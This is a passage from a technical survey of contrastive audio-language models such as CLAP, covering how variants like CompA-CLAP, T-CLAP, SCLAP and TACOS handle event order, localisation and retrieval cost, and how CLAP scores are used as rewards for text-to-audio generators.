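The training data may explain more. The team told GPT-4 to swap two sources' actions only if the result made sense. "A baby cries while a man talks" can become "a baby talks while a man cries", but "a woman talks nearby as water pours" can't be swapped because water can't talk. Many captions therefore have no hard negative for attributes. The captions for the composed clips come from labels such as "Hammer" and "Jet engine", and the printed examples of false captions change only the order or overlap of sounds.

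An image model shows a similar imbalance. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9 points on a word-order test but only 5.8 on an attribute test. However, the wrong captions in the word-order test are scrambled sentences, so a model can reject many of them for bad grammar.

### Where CompA-CLAP uses order

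A model that ignores order could in principle reach a text score of 50% on items with two pairs, so CompA-CLAP's 40.7% is not proof that it uses order. The results for particular sounds are more convincing:

| Sounds in the item | Text score | Audio score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and a bell | 77.1% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Speech and a land animal | 71.2% | 68.4% | 63.8% |
| Woman speaking and music | 65.2% | 60.1% | 58.2% |
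| Speech and another human sound | 21.2% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Tools and construction | 20.1% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| Eruption and a stream | 12.3% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

The text scores in the first three rows are above 50%, so the model must be using order for those sounds, although some of these groups may contain only a few dozen items. In the last three rows, it does no better than ordinary CLAP models do overall. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the failures to sounds that resemble each other and sounds that are rare in AudioSet. This is plausible, because a model can't put two sounds in order if it can't tell them apart. The model's ability to use order therefore doesn't extend to every pair of sounds a caption might name.

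### T-CLAP and the T-Classify test

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LAION-CLAP to make T-CLAP. They used the two-caption term from above and added half of it to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLAP}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}$$

(They print the term without a temperature. If the similarities are cosines, a gap of 0.10 would then lower the penalty only from 0.693 to 0.644, so the model would need a much larger gap to satisfy the loss.)

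The team created hard negatives in two ways. They combined ESC-50 recordings into 50,000 ten-second clips, joined the labels into captions with phrases such as "followed by", and swapped the sounds in each caption to make the negative. They also had a language model such as ChatGPT rewrite the AudioCaps and Clotho captions with the events in a different order. To preserve the model's retrieval performance, they included 1.9 million training clips with machine-written captions and no hard negatives.

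The team's own test, T-Classify, has two parts. In one, the model chooses between a clip's correct caption and a reordered one. In the other, it chooses which of two clips matches a caption.

| | Choosing the caption | Choosing the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| MS-CLAP (2023 model) | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| LAION-CLAP | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| T-CLAP | 87.2% | 72.0% |

The 87.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the machine-written negatives used the word "first" or separated events with commas, and that the model overfitted to these patterns. They added the ESC-50 clips partly to reduce this overfitting, since the true and false captions for those clips follow the same templates. But the test uses the same three datasets as training, so its wrong captions probably contain the same patterns.

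Suppose a share $p$ of the wrong captions in the test have such a pattern. A model that rejects those captions and guesses on the rest is right $(1+p)/2$ of the time. If $p$ were 0.74, it would score 87% without using the audio. The actual share is unknown. A classifier trained to separate true from false captions using only the text would show how much of the score the wording can explain.

Choosing between two clips for the same caption is a better test, because the caption's wording can't favour either clip. T-CLAP's 72.0% is well above guessing, so the model does respond to order. However, this part of the test uses only combined ESC-50 recordings. The recordings were new to the model, but it had trained on the same kinds of sound, joined in the same way.

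### T-CLAP inside a generator

Yuan and colleagues also trained three versions of the audio generator AudioLDM, one each with MS-CLAP, LAION-CLAP and T-CLAP as the text encoder. Listeners rated how well clips from the last two versions followed the timing in the prompt, and the mean rating rose from 2.8 with LAION-CLAP to 3.8 with T-CLAP. The rating for overall quality rose only from 3.5 to 3.7, which suggests that T-CLAP helped with order in particular. Yuan and colleagues don't report the number of listeners or a margin of error.

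This result is good evidence that T-CLAP's vectors contain usable information about order, because learning only to reject captions with telltale wording would not help a generator put the dog before the car. If the team followed AudioLDM's usual method, which trains the generator on audio vectors and then generates from text vectors, the two kinds of vectors must also represent order in a similar way.

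Here CLAP encoded the text prompts for AudioLDM and was not used as a reward to score the finished clips. A generator can learn to use even a small difference between two text vectors if the difference is consistent. A reward has to score a finished clip correctly despite differences in loudness, background noise and everything else that affects the similarity, and the listeners' ratings don't show whether T-CLAP can do that.

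### TeminAL, the other T-CLAP

Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues (2024) also use the name T-CLAP for a different model in *Temporal Enhancement of Contrastive Audio-Language Models*. Their training method, TeminAL, distinguishes it from Yuan and colleagues' model.

TeminAL first trains the model to distinguish clips with one sound from clips with two, using captions such as "combined sound of" followed by the two labels. The reasoning is that a model has to recognise two sounds in a clip before it can learn their order. Given two ESC-50 sounds in succession, the original MS-CLAP ranked both correct labels at the top only 9.6% of the time.

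The second stage combines each pair of sounds in three ways: one after the other, in the reverse order, and both at once. The clips and captions for each version serve as hard negatives for the other two, so the model also has to pick the right clip for a caption, which the first stage of CompA-CLAP never requires. The training set has only 7,350 pairs, and the team updated about a tenth of the model's weights in 14 hours on a consumer graphics card. Afterwards, the model ranked both correct labels at the top for 46.8% of the clips with successive sounds and 62.3% of those with overlapping sounds.

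Sinha and colleagues tested order by giving the models a clip and three captions of the form "dog before car", "car before dog" and "dog while car". They also tried wording that was not in TeminAL's training, such as "The first sound is" followed by a label.

| | Three captions, first part | Three captions, second part | New wording for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP (2022 model) | 33.3% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
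| LAION-CLAP | 34.9% | 34.6% | 26.4% |
| CompA-CLAP | 54.5% | 49.9% | 36.8% |
| TeminAL | 54.6% | 56.8% | 32.5% |

With three captions, guessing would score 33.3%, so both retrained models clearly learned something. For CompA-CLAP, this is a useful result from a test its developers did not design. But the models need not have learned order. A model that could distinguish overlapping sounds from successive ones, but couldn't identify which came first, would get every overlapping clip right and half of the others. It would score about 67% if the three kinds of clip were equally common, and 50% on successive sounds alone. None of the results is far enough above these levels to show that a model could identify which sound came first.

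The new wording produced worse results. The model had to choose two of four statements: the dog is the first sound, the dog is the second, the car is the first, and the car is the second. Under the paper's scoring rule, it got full credit for two correct choices and half credit for one. Random choices would average 50%, because one of the six possible pairs contains two correct statements and four contain one. All four models scored below chance, unless the actual scoring was stricter than described.

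Sinha and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept. They state that it does not achieve a general understanding of time beyond ESC-50, and suggest that it would need a better text encoder to do so. The model is also worse at ordinary classification, with 75.1% accuracy on ESC-50 compared with 82.6% for the original CLAP.

### A loss that compares captions with captions

Oncescu and colleagues, whose retrieval model ignored order even on synthetic clips, tried a loss that doesn't involve audio. For each caption that describes a sequence, a program writes two versions with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning. For "Bird sings followed by dog barks", one true version is "Bird sings before dog barks" and one false version is "Bird sings after dog barks". For a caption $t$ with a true version $t^+$ and a false version $t^-$, the penalty is

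$$\max\big(0,\;0.2-s(t,t^+)+s(t,t^-)\big)$$

If the true version has a similarity of 0.95 to the caption and the false one 0.97, the penalty is 0.22. It reaches zero once the true version's similarity is 0.2 higher than the false one's. That is a large gap for CLAP, because swapping two sounds usually moves a caption's vector much less. Oncescu and colleagues averaged this penalty over the captions, multiplied it by 10 and added it to the ordinary loss for matching captions to clips.

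The table shows recall at 1 for the models trained with the added loss. The last two columns compare the average drop in recall when the captions stated the wrong order.

| Training and test captions | True order | Sounds swapped | Connecting word changed | Average fall, ordinary loss | Average fall, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 69.4% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 0.1 points | 26.9 points |
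| AudioCaps, reworded | 48.3% | 39.4% | 38.4% | 3.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Clotho | 30.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 0.7 points | 5.6 points |

A larger fall in recall is better here, because a model that uses order should not match a clip to a false caption. The two kinds of false caption lowered recall by similar amounts, as expected if the model uses the connecting words.

This loss also makes it harder for the model to identify false captions by their wording, because the same program writes the true and false versions, and words such as "before" and "after" can occur in both. The effect on the synthetic clips, whose captions are accurate and follow simple rules, is therefore strong evidence that the model learned order. The effect is much smaller on human captions. Some of those captions give the wrong order, and the recordings are more complicated.

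### AF-CLAP: more captions of both kinds

*Audio Flamingo 2* (Ghosh, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes AF-CLAP, the largest model of this type, which was trained on about 8 million pairs of clips and captions to supply audio features to a language model. A language model wrote additional captions for training, giving each clip three true captions in different words and three false versions of each. In the paper's example, "A dog barking followed by the sound of a train approaching" has a true variant that replaces "train" with "railcar" and a false variant that also replaces "followed by" with "preceded by".

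Let $P_i$ be the set of true captions for clip $i$ and $N_i$ the set of its false ones. For a batch of $B$ clips, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\sum_{t\in P_i}e^{s(a_i,t)/\tau}}{\sum_{t\in N_i}e^{s(a_i,t)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{t\in P_j}e^{s(a_i,t)/\tau}}$$

The true variants train the model to handle paraphrases, while the false ones penalise it for ignoring structure. RobustCLAP was not trained on such false captions.

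*Audio Flamingo 2* compares this loss with the standard one on the same data. With the new loss, recall at 1 for finding clips rose from 36.8% to 37.3% on AudioCaps and from 16.5% to 17.3% on Clotho. These small gains suggest that the new loss doesn't harm ordinary retrieval, but a model can largely pass these tests by matching keywords. When AF-CLAP supplied the features for the language model, the new loss also raised the average score on MMAU, a test of audio reasoning, from 66.8% to 69.0%. The language model receives detailed audio features instead of a CLAP score, so this result doesn't show how well AF-CLAP's own scores would distinguish two captions with different event orders.

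### Telltale wording and true "negatives"

How a team writes its hard negatives affects what a model can learn from them. Ghosh and colleagues show that a simple word-swapping program turns "Someone sneezes, a crowd laughs" into "crowd sneezes, a Someone laughs", which a model could reject for its grammar alone. GPT-4's version, "Someone laughs, a crowd sneezes", is grammatical, but a sneezing crowd is less likely than a laughing one, so a text prior could still help a model reject it.

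AF-CLAP's example may contain another misleading cue. Human-written captions often use "followed by" and almost never "preceded by". If the true variants keep the original connecting words while the false ones reverse them, "preceded by" will occur mostly in false captions. A model could then learn to give any caption with "preceded by" a low score, even when it is correct. Woo and colleagues found that CLAP scores change when captions are reworded without changing their meaning, so this cue may be easy to learn. Training on negated captions could similarly teach a model to reject every caption that contains "no".

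Some of the hard negatives GPT-4 wrote for CompA-CLAP correctly describe the original clip. For the caption "The entire time a loud static sound is joined with a constant clicking", one negative is "The entire time a constant clicking accompanies a loud static sound", which means the same thing. For "Wood thumping then clanking followed by metal snapping", GPT-4 wrote "The sound of metal snapping after wood thumping and clanking", which also fits the clip. Such negatives train the model to push a clip away from a correct description, and since the meaning is the same, it can only do so by responding to the wording. It isn't clear how common they are in the full training set.

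CompA's text test guards against these shortcuts the same way it guards against text priors. CompA-CLAP's results on order are therefore better evidence than T-CLAP's 87.2%, even though they are much lower.

### Familiar sounds and phrases

CompA has a different weakness as a test of CompA-CLAP. Its order items and much of the model's fine-tuning data come from AudioSet Strong, so the model has already trained on many similar recordings. CompA-CLAP has trouble with unfamiliar prepositions, and TeminAL does poorly on "The first sound is", which suggests that the models learn particular ways of expressing order more readily than order itself.

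A fairer test would use new kinds of sound and new phrases, and would mention the later sound first in half of the captions. It would also include both orders of each pair of sounds, with each caption true of only one of the clips. Cheng and Lerch's pairs of music mixes include both orders in this way, but none of the retrained models is among the four contrastive models they tested. In 2026, Kuan and colleagues still used CompA-CLAP as the leading specialised baseline, but they too tested it on CompA, the benchmark its developers designed.

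Research on images gives more reason for caution. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on hard negatives do well on wrong captions made by the same rules as the training negatives, but often fail when the captions have a slightly different structure. They cite earlier work which found that many such methods exploit biases in the test sets, and warn that this kind of training can damage retrieval and classification.

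### The cost to ordinary retrieval

The audio results show less damage than that warning suggests. Ghosh and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed CompA-CLAP's recall at 1 for finding clips from 35.9% to 36.1% on AudioCaps and from 17.0% to 16.8% on Clotho. But *Audio Flamingo 2*, which shares several authors with the CompA paper, lists lower results for the same model, including a recall at 10 on AudioCaps of 81.6% instead of 90.2%. That difference is much larger than any effect of the fine-tuning, so it's hard to say whether fine-tuning made CompA-CLAP worse at retrieval.

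T-CLAP's recall at 1 for finding clips on AudioCaps rose from 34.2% to 39.7%, but its recall at 5 for finding captions on Clotho fell from 51.2% to 44.9%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because most of their training clips lasted ten seconds, while Clotho's are longer. They also trained on far more data than LAION-CLAP had, which could hide any harm from the hard negatives. Oncescu and colleagues better isolated the effect of their added loss by training on the same clips with and without it. With the loss, recall at 1 for finding clips fell by 1.5 points on the reworded AudioCaps captions and 0.6 points on Clotho, and recall at 1 for finding captions on Clotho fell by 2.8 points.

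Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the image model SigLIP without hard negatives, training it to match pictures with short phrases from their captions, such as "a red couch", as well as with the full captions. A model can usually match a long caption to its picture from the individual words alone. This often fails for a short phrase, because many pictures contain a couch and something red, so the model has to link the colour to the object. During training, the model also uses each phrase to select the relevant parts of the picture before combining them into one vector. The fine-tuned model did better than SigLIP on tests of sentence structure and image retrieval, with a modest loss in classification. Phrases such as "a distorted guitar" could serve the same purpose for music. Kaloga and Kodrasi's SCLAP also leaves the captions as they are and changes how the model aligns sound with text.

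## Matching frames and words instead of single vectors

Pooling can discard the order of the frames, so several teams have built models that compare the frames themselves with the text. These models can often find when a described sound occurs (localisation).

A model may locate sounds in time but not use those times when it scores a sentence about their order. For example, finding the dog at second 2 and the car at second 6 gives it the information it needs to reject "a car passes, then a dog barks", but it may compute the score without that information.

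### The best frame for each word

One simple way to compare two sequences is to find the most similar frame for each word and add up the similarities. Text search systems use this rule under the name MaxSim, which *LEMUR* (2026) defines for queries and documents. For word vectors $y_j$ and frame vectors $x_i$, it is

$$\text{MaxSim}=\sum_j\max_i\;(y_j\cdot x_i)$$

Suppose a clip has one frame of barking and one of a passing car, with these invented similarities:

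| | Barking frame | Car frame |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "car" | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The best matches add up to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Putting the car first in the clip only swaps the columns, and putting it first in the caption only swaps the rows. Neither swap changes the largest value for each word, so both captions score 1.5 with both clips.

The rule also ignores counts, because a single bark can match "dog" as well as five barks can. It could handle "rain without thunder" worse than averaging does, because "thunder" would match a single clap and raise the total, even though that clap makes the caption false.

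Order can affect the total if the vectors encode position. Suppose each similarity rises by 0.05 when a sound occurs where the caption places it, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The correct caption then scores 1.6 and the reversed one 1.4. A text encoder could do this even for "a car passes after a dog barks", by giving "dog" a vector that matches early barking, but it would have to learn this from training.

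The other option is a matching rule that uses position, such as one that requires matches to occur in the same order in the audio and the text.

### How SCLAP aligns the two sequences

SCLAP, the model by Kaloga and Kodrasi, uses such a rule. Its audio encoder produces 1,491 frame vectors per clip, and its text encoder produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The model projects all of them to 1,024 dimensions and scales them to unit length.

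A small network $w$ then gives each frame a number, and a softmax turns these numbers into importance weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{w(x_i)/\theta}}{\sum_k e^{w(x_k)/\theta}}$$

The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frames. A separate network calculates weights $\beta_j$ for the words in the same way. Neither network takes the other sequence as input, so each has to learn which frames or words usually matter.

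The next step is optimal transport, a method of matching one set of weights to another. One can picture the frame weights as segments laid end to end along a strip of length 1, and the word weights as segments along a second strip beside it. The length of the overlap between frame $i$ and word $j$ is $\gamma_{ij}$. Because both strips keep their original order, earlier frames go with earlier words. The score is

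$$s=\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,(x_i\cdot y_j)$$

This example uses the similarities from the table and gives the barking frame a weight of 0.6, the car frame 0.4 and each word 0.5. For "a dog barks, then a car passes", the barking frame overlaps with "dog" by 0.5 and with "car" by 0.1, and the car frame overlaps with "car" by 0.4. Weighting each similarity by its overlap gives a score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.70. The reversed caption scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

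Kaloga and Kodrasi train with the ordinary CLAP loss but replace cosine similarity with this score. They don't add reordered captions or timestamps.

The alignment follows the order in which a caption mentions the sounds, which is not always the order in which it says they happened. "A car passes after a dog barks" is true of the clip but mentions the car first, so it would also score 0.22 if the words kept the same vectors. Kaloga and Kodrasi acknowledge that captions can mention events in any order, but argue that the model can cope by giving some positions almost no weight. If all the text weight went to "car", this caption's score would rise to 0.40, but the score would then contain nothing about the dog.

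After training, SCLAP can also skip the transport and take the cosine between the weighted average of the frames and the weighted average of the words. In the example, this gives both captions the same score, because a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its parts.

Kaloga and Kodrasi found little difference between the two versions in ordinary retrieval. On Clotho, recall at 1 was 19.4% with transport, 19.2% with the weighted averages and 19.3% for a CLAP model with the same encoders. A test of event order could show a much larger difference between the two versions, but the paper has no such test, and none for binding, negation or counts.

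### How well SCLAP locates sounds

To locate a sound, SCLAP compares each frame with the weighted average of the caption's words. Kaloga and Kodrasi tested this on CASTELLA, a set of one- to five-minute recordings. They cropped the recordings to leave different amounts of audio around the described event. A prediction counted as correct if it overlapped the true stretch for at least 30% of the total time the two covered. The table gives the share of first predictions that were correct. TAP is a model that uses the caption's vector to choose which frames to emphasise.

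| Length of audio | CLAP | TAP | SCLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15.6% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| 40 seconds | 12.3% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| 80 seconds | 8.3% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| 160 seconds | 6.9% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| 320 seconds (whole recording) | 6.1% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

SCLAP does best with 40 seconds of audio or more, but its lead over CLAP doesn't grow steadily. The lead peaks at 2.5 points with 160 seconds and drops to 1.5 points for whole recordings. The size of the lead on whole recordings is uncertain because the standard deviation across three training runs was about one point. The results are also low in absolute terms. With a required overlap of 70%, SCLAP was correct for only 1.0% of the captions.

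On the shorter clips of AudioSet Strong, SCLAP raised the score from 72.4 to 76.1 on a measure of how well frame scores separate active from inactive sounds. Kaloga and Kodrasi describe this as localisation without timestamps in training, but the audio encoder they started from had already been trained on AudioSet Strong's timed labels. The comparison with CLAP is still fair because both models used that encoder.

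### Shared codewords in MGA-CLAP

An earlier model, MGA-CLAP, connects frames and words through a shared list of 4,096 learned vectors called codewords (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Multi-grained Alignment for Contrastive Language-Audio Pre-training*). It scores a clip against each codeword using the clip's most similar frame, and a caption using its most similar word. A function then converts these scores into weights, most of them zero, and the weighted sum of the codewords becomes the vector for the clip or caption.

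Matching frames to words makes localisation much better. On DESED, a test of detecting household sounds, the detection score rose from 13.1 out of 100 for a comparable CLAP model to 26.4. Using the average over frames instead of the best-matching frame lowered the score to 15.3.

But taking the best frame ignores event order, just as MaxSim does. If barking activates one codeword and a passing car activates another, the clip's vector is the same whichever sound comes first, unless the frame vectors encode position.

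Another of the team's changes may even make order harder to represent. They removed the step in the audio encoder's last block that mixes information between frames, because mixing blurred local sounds. With the codebook in place and before a final change to the loss, this raised the DESED score from 20.1 to 26.5. A frame that describes only its own moment is useful for finding a bark, but it can't reflect what came before it. Earlier blocks still mix the frames, so some information about preceding sounds may survive. The team tested retrieval, classification, tagging and localisation, but not order, binding, negation or counts.

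### Captions with start and end times

Another approach is to train the model on data that marks when each sound occurs. For *TACOS* (Primus, Schmid and Widmer, 2025), 337 students marked the sounds in 12,358 Freesound recordings and described each marked stretch in a sentence. This produced 47,748 captions with start and end times.

The training loss asks each frame to pick the caption for its stretch. For a frame vector $x$ with the correct caption vector $d^+$, it is

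$$-\log\frac{e^{x\cdot d^+/\tau}}{e^{x\cdot d^+/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{x\cdot d^-/\tau}}$$

The wrong captions $d^-$ all come from other recordings. In a clip of a dog and then a car, the loss therefore requires a barking frame to match "a dog barks" better than "rain falls on a roof", but it doesn't require the frame to match "a dog barks" better than "a car passes". A model could do fairly well on this loss by matching every frame to both sounds in the clip.

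Training on the timed captions nevertheless improved localisation. On 50 kinds of sound from AudioSet Strong, the detection score was 4.6 before this training, 12.4 after training on whole-clip captions of the same recordings, and 18.0 after training on the timed ones. A detector trained on AudioSet Strong's own labels scored 54.3.

Primus and colleagues cite CLAP's insensitivity to order as a reason for the project, but they tested only detection and retrieval. The model also doesn't learn words such as "before" from the timed captions, because the students had to write each caption independently of the others.

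A program could still turn the annotations into true and false captions about order, counts and missing sounds. The start times show which sound came first. The students marked repeated sounds separately if they heard a pause between them, which gives counts. They also had to mark everything audible, so a missing label is some evidence that the sound was absent.

### Yes or no for every frame

Meta's PE-A-Frame, described in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang et al., 2025), avoids the weakness in the TACOS loss. The model compares each frame with the vector for a description of one sound and learns to decide whether that sound is active. In 70% of training steps, the description is only of a sound that occurs in the clip, so the model has to give "dog barking" a high score during the barks and a low one while the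 car passes. The other steps also include sounds from other clips in the batch.

Vyas and colleagues fine-tuned PE-A-Frame on about 14,000 hours of audio, most of it synthetic. On DESED it scored 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for FlexSED, another detector that accepts free text. They tested it only on detection, so there are no results for order, binding, negation or counts.

*FineLAP* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of training with ordinary CLAP training. Training without the frame-level loss lowered the DESED score from 0.344 to 0.021, but lowered recall at 1 for finding AudioCaps clips only from 45.7% to 44.4%. A model can therefore be good at ordinary retrieval and almost unable to locate sounds. FineLAP also keeps a separate vector for the whole clip, so its score for a full caption is still a cosine between two vectors. The paper lists retrieval that depends on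 time, and questions about time, as future work.

Localisation results also vary between tests. *FLAM* (2025) reports that its frame scores followed the true event times better than MGA-CLAP's on one set of sounds, with correlations of 0.41 for FLAM and 0.26 for MGA-CLAP. In the FineLAP comparison on DESED, however, FLAM scored 0.094 and MGA-CLAP 0.264.

### Audio vectors that depend on the text

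TP-CLAP (Li, Doddipatla and Woodland, July 2026) still produces one vector for the audio, but it uses the text to do so. Two blocks of cross-attention let each audio frame draw on the words of a prompt before the model pools the frames. Given the prompt "Which sound comes first?", the model could in principle keep the information about order and produce a vector close to the one for "dog" if a dog comes first.

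TP-CLAP was trained on 310,000 multiple-choice questions about sound and music. On the sound questions in MMAU, an audio reasoning test, it reached 71.5%. A CLAP model trained on the same questions without cross-attention reached 64.6%, so access to the question before pooling seems to help. The paper does not break down the results by question type or test order, binding, negation or counts separately.

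TP-CLAP also finds recordings that share a chosen property with another recording. On NSynth, a collection of single musical notes, adding a question about the instrument raised average precision from 22.0% to 45.0%. This task involves recognising a property rather than binding properties to different sounds, because each recording has only one instrument. For ordinary caption retrieval, TP-CLAP doesn't use the cross-attention, so it scores captions in the usual way.

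### From event times to a judgment of order

Judging event order requires knowing both when the sounds occur in the audio and what order the caption describes. In Wang and colleagues' program for separating sounds, a language model lists the sounds in a caption and the relation between each pair, and the program compares these relations with the start times it finds in the audio. The score is Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a caption describes a dog, a car and a horn in that order, and the clip has the dog, the horn and then the car, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the score is 1/3. The method can handle "after" because it doesn't rely on the order in which the caption mentions the sounds.

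Rough start times may be enough to judge the order of events. If the dog starts at second 2 and the car at second 6, an error of one second in each start time doesn't change which came first. The same error could greatly lower a detection score that depends on accurate boundaries.

Language models that accept audio show a similar gap. On *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test with long recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 59.6% of questions about order, but only 22.9% of questions whose answer was a point in time. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and the gap was smaller for other Gemini models. On one question, several models recognised the right event but placed it at times such as 15:57 or 16:26 instead of 16:06.

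The independent tests leave the same gap as the developers' own, because neither the CompA results from Kuan and colleagues nor the negation tests by Kuan and Lee include any of the frame-based models or TP-CLAP. SCLAP's transport score would be the most interesting to try on CompA's order items, provided the results were reported separately for captions that mention the earlier sound first and captions that mention it second.

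### The cost of keeping the frames

An ordinary CLAP search needs one dot product per clip and caption. With SCLAP's 1,491 frames and a caption of 20 tokens, the comparisons would take:

| Method | Dot products per clip and caption |
|---|---|
| CLAP, or SCLAP with weighted averages | 1 |
| Comparing each frame with one text vector | 1,491 |
| SCLAP with transport | at most 1,510 |
| Best frame for each word | 29,820 |

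Transport takes less computation than the best-frame rule because two strips cut into 1,491 and 20 segments can have at most 1,510 overlaps. Storing a clip's frame vectors takes about 6 megabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 4 kilobytes for a single vector.

TP-CLAP is only slightly larger than the CLAP model it extends (219 million parameters versus 199 million), but its cross-attention has to run again for every combination of clip and prompt. For searches that start from a recording, the researchers avoid most of this computation by conditioning only the query and storing one ordinary vector for each clip in the library.

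*AMES* (2026), a design for searching documents and media, reduces the computing MaxSim needs by making a shortlist with a fast approximate search and calculating the full score only for the shortlisted items. The same approach would suit queries about event order. An ordinary CLAP search could find clips with a dog and a car, and a slower method could then check which came first. Grading a generator doesn't need a shortlist because there is only one clip to compare with each prompt, and 30,000 dot products take far less computing than generating the clip.

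## What happens when the score is used as a reward

The CLAP score is a convenient reward for ranking a generator's outputs or training on them, because it can rate any clip against any prompt without a listener or a reference recording. But errors in the score matter more here than in evaluation, because they can change what the generator produces as well as misstate how good it is.

### Picking the best of several clips

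The simplest use needs no training. A generator makes N clips for one prompt, CLAP scores them, and the user keeps the clip with the highest score. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TangoFlux* with their own text-to-audio generator. Choosing from 15 clips instead of taking the first one raised the average CLAP score from 0.480 to 0.502. They ranked the clips with one LAION-CLAP checkpoint and measured the result with another, but the two are closely related, so some rise was likely whether or not the chosen clips were better.

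Hung and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on CLAP. An audio tagger labels the generated clip and a real recording that has the same caption, and the KL divergence measures how much the labels differ. It fell from 1.15 to 1.11, a small improvement. They conclude that CLAP can serve as a reward. Their results support this for getting the right sounds, but the test can't show whether CLAP picks clips with the right order, because a tagger would give a clip nearly the same labels if the dog and the car changed places.

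### CLAP-ranked preference optimisation

Hung and colleagues then trained TangoFlux on such rankings, a method they call CLAP-ranked preference optimisation (CRPO). The model had already learned from about 445,000 captioned clips. CRPO added five rounds of training, each with four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from the AudioCaps training captions.
2. Generate five clips for each prompt with the current model.
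3. Score the clips with LAION-CLAP, and call the highest-scoring clip the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
4. Train the model on the 20,000 pairs of winners and losers.

The loss adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training on pairs of better and worse outputs. TangoFlux turns noise into audio in small steps, and at each step it predicts how the noisy version should change. Let $E_\theta(x)$ be the model's squared error in these predictions for clip $x$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the error of a frozen copy from before the round. For a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$, the loss is

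$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)+E_\theta(x^w)$$

$$m=\beta\Big[\big(E_{\text{ref}}(x^w)-E_\theta(x^w)\big)-\big(E_{\text{ref}}(x^l)-E_\theta(x^l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin $m$ is positive if training has helped the model's predictions for the winner more than those for the loser. A model could also raise $m$ by getting worse at both clips, as long as it got worse faster at the loser. The second term, $E_\theta(x^w)$, discourages this.

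The CLAP scores only determine which clip wins and don't appear in the loss, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 0.2.

Over the five rounds, the CLAP score rose from 0.431 to 0.480 and the KL divergence fell from 1.22 to 1.15. Listeners ranked TangoFlux first of four generators for relevance to the prompt, with a mean rank of 1.1. But the version without CRPO was not among the four, so the ranking doesn't show how much CRPO contributed. The new clips in each round mattered, because when Hung and colleagues reused the same pairs throughout, the CLAP score fell after the second round and ended lower than after the first.

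In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used CRPO as the last training stage of a small music generator, with 2,000 pairs. The CLAP score rose from 0.283 to 0.285, which they describe as within noise. An earlier stage raised the score more, from 0.262 to 0.290. In that stage, they generated about 630 clips, ranked them by an equal blend of the CLAP score and a learned estimate of human preference, and trained further with extra copies of the best 64.

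### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the size of each score as well as the ranking. The generator makes a group of $G$ clips for one prompt, and each clip gets a reward $R_i$. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonate*, write it, the advantage of clip $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes clips with a positive advantage more likely and clips with a negative advantage less likely.

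Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, applied GRPO to TangoFlux in March 2026. They first fine-tuned the model on more detailed captions written by language models. They then tried a CLAP reward, a reward based on KL divergence, and one based on Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which measures how far a set of generated clips differs from a set of real ones. They also tried the sum of all three:

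$$R=R_{\text{CLAP}}+R_{\text{KL}}+R_{\text{FAD}}$$

| Reward | CLAP score (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.546 | 1.028 | 161.9 |
| CLAP only | 0.565 | 1.060 | 171.8 |
| KL only | 0.559 | 1.021 | 167.5 |
| FAD only | 0.553 | 1.090 | 157.7 |
| All three | 0.567 | 1.012 | 158.8 |

Training on the CLAP score alone raised that score but worsened the other two measures, while the combined reward improved all three. The gains in CLAP score are smaller than the margins of about 0.03 that Gu and colleagues report for them. The detailed captions raised the score much more, from 0.326 to 0.546, before any GRPO. The study did not measure order, counts or exclusions.

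Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify irrelevant differences. Suppose a generator makes four clips for "a dog barks, then a car passes", and all four contain both sounds. In this invented example, a clean recording adds 0.006 to the score compared with one that has background hiss, and the right order adds 0.001:

| Clip | CLAP score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, clean | 0.447 | +1.15 |
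| Wrong order, clean | 0.446 | +0.82 |
| Right order, hiss | 0.441 | −0.82 |
| Wrong order, hiss | 0.440 | −1.15 |

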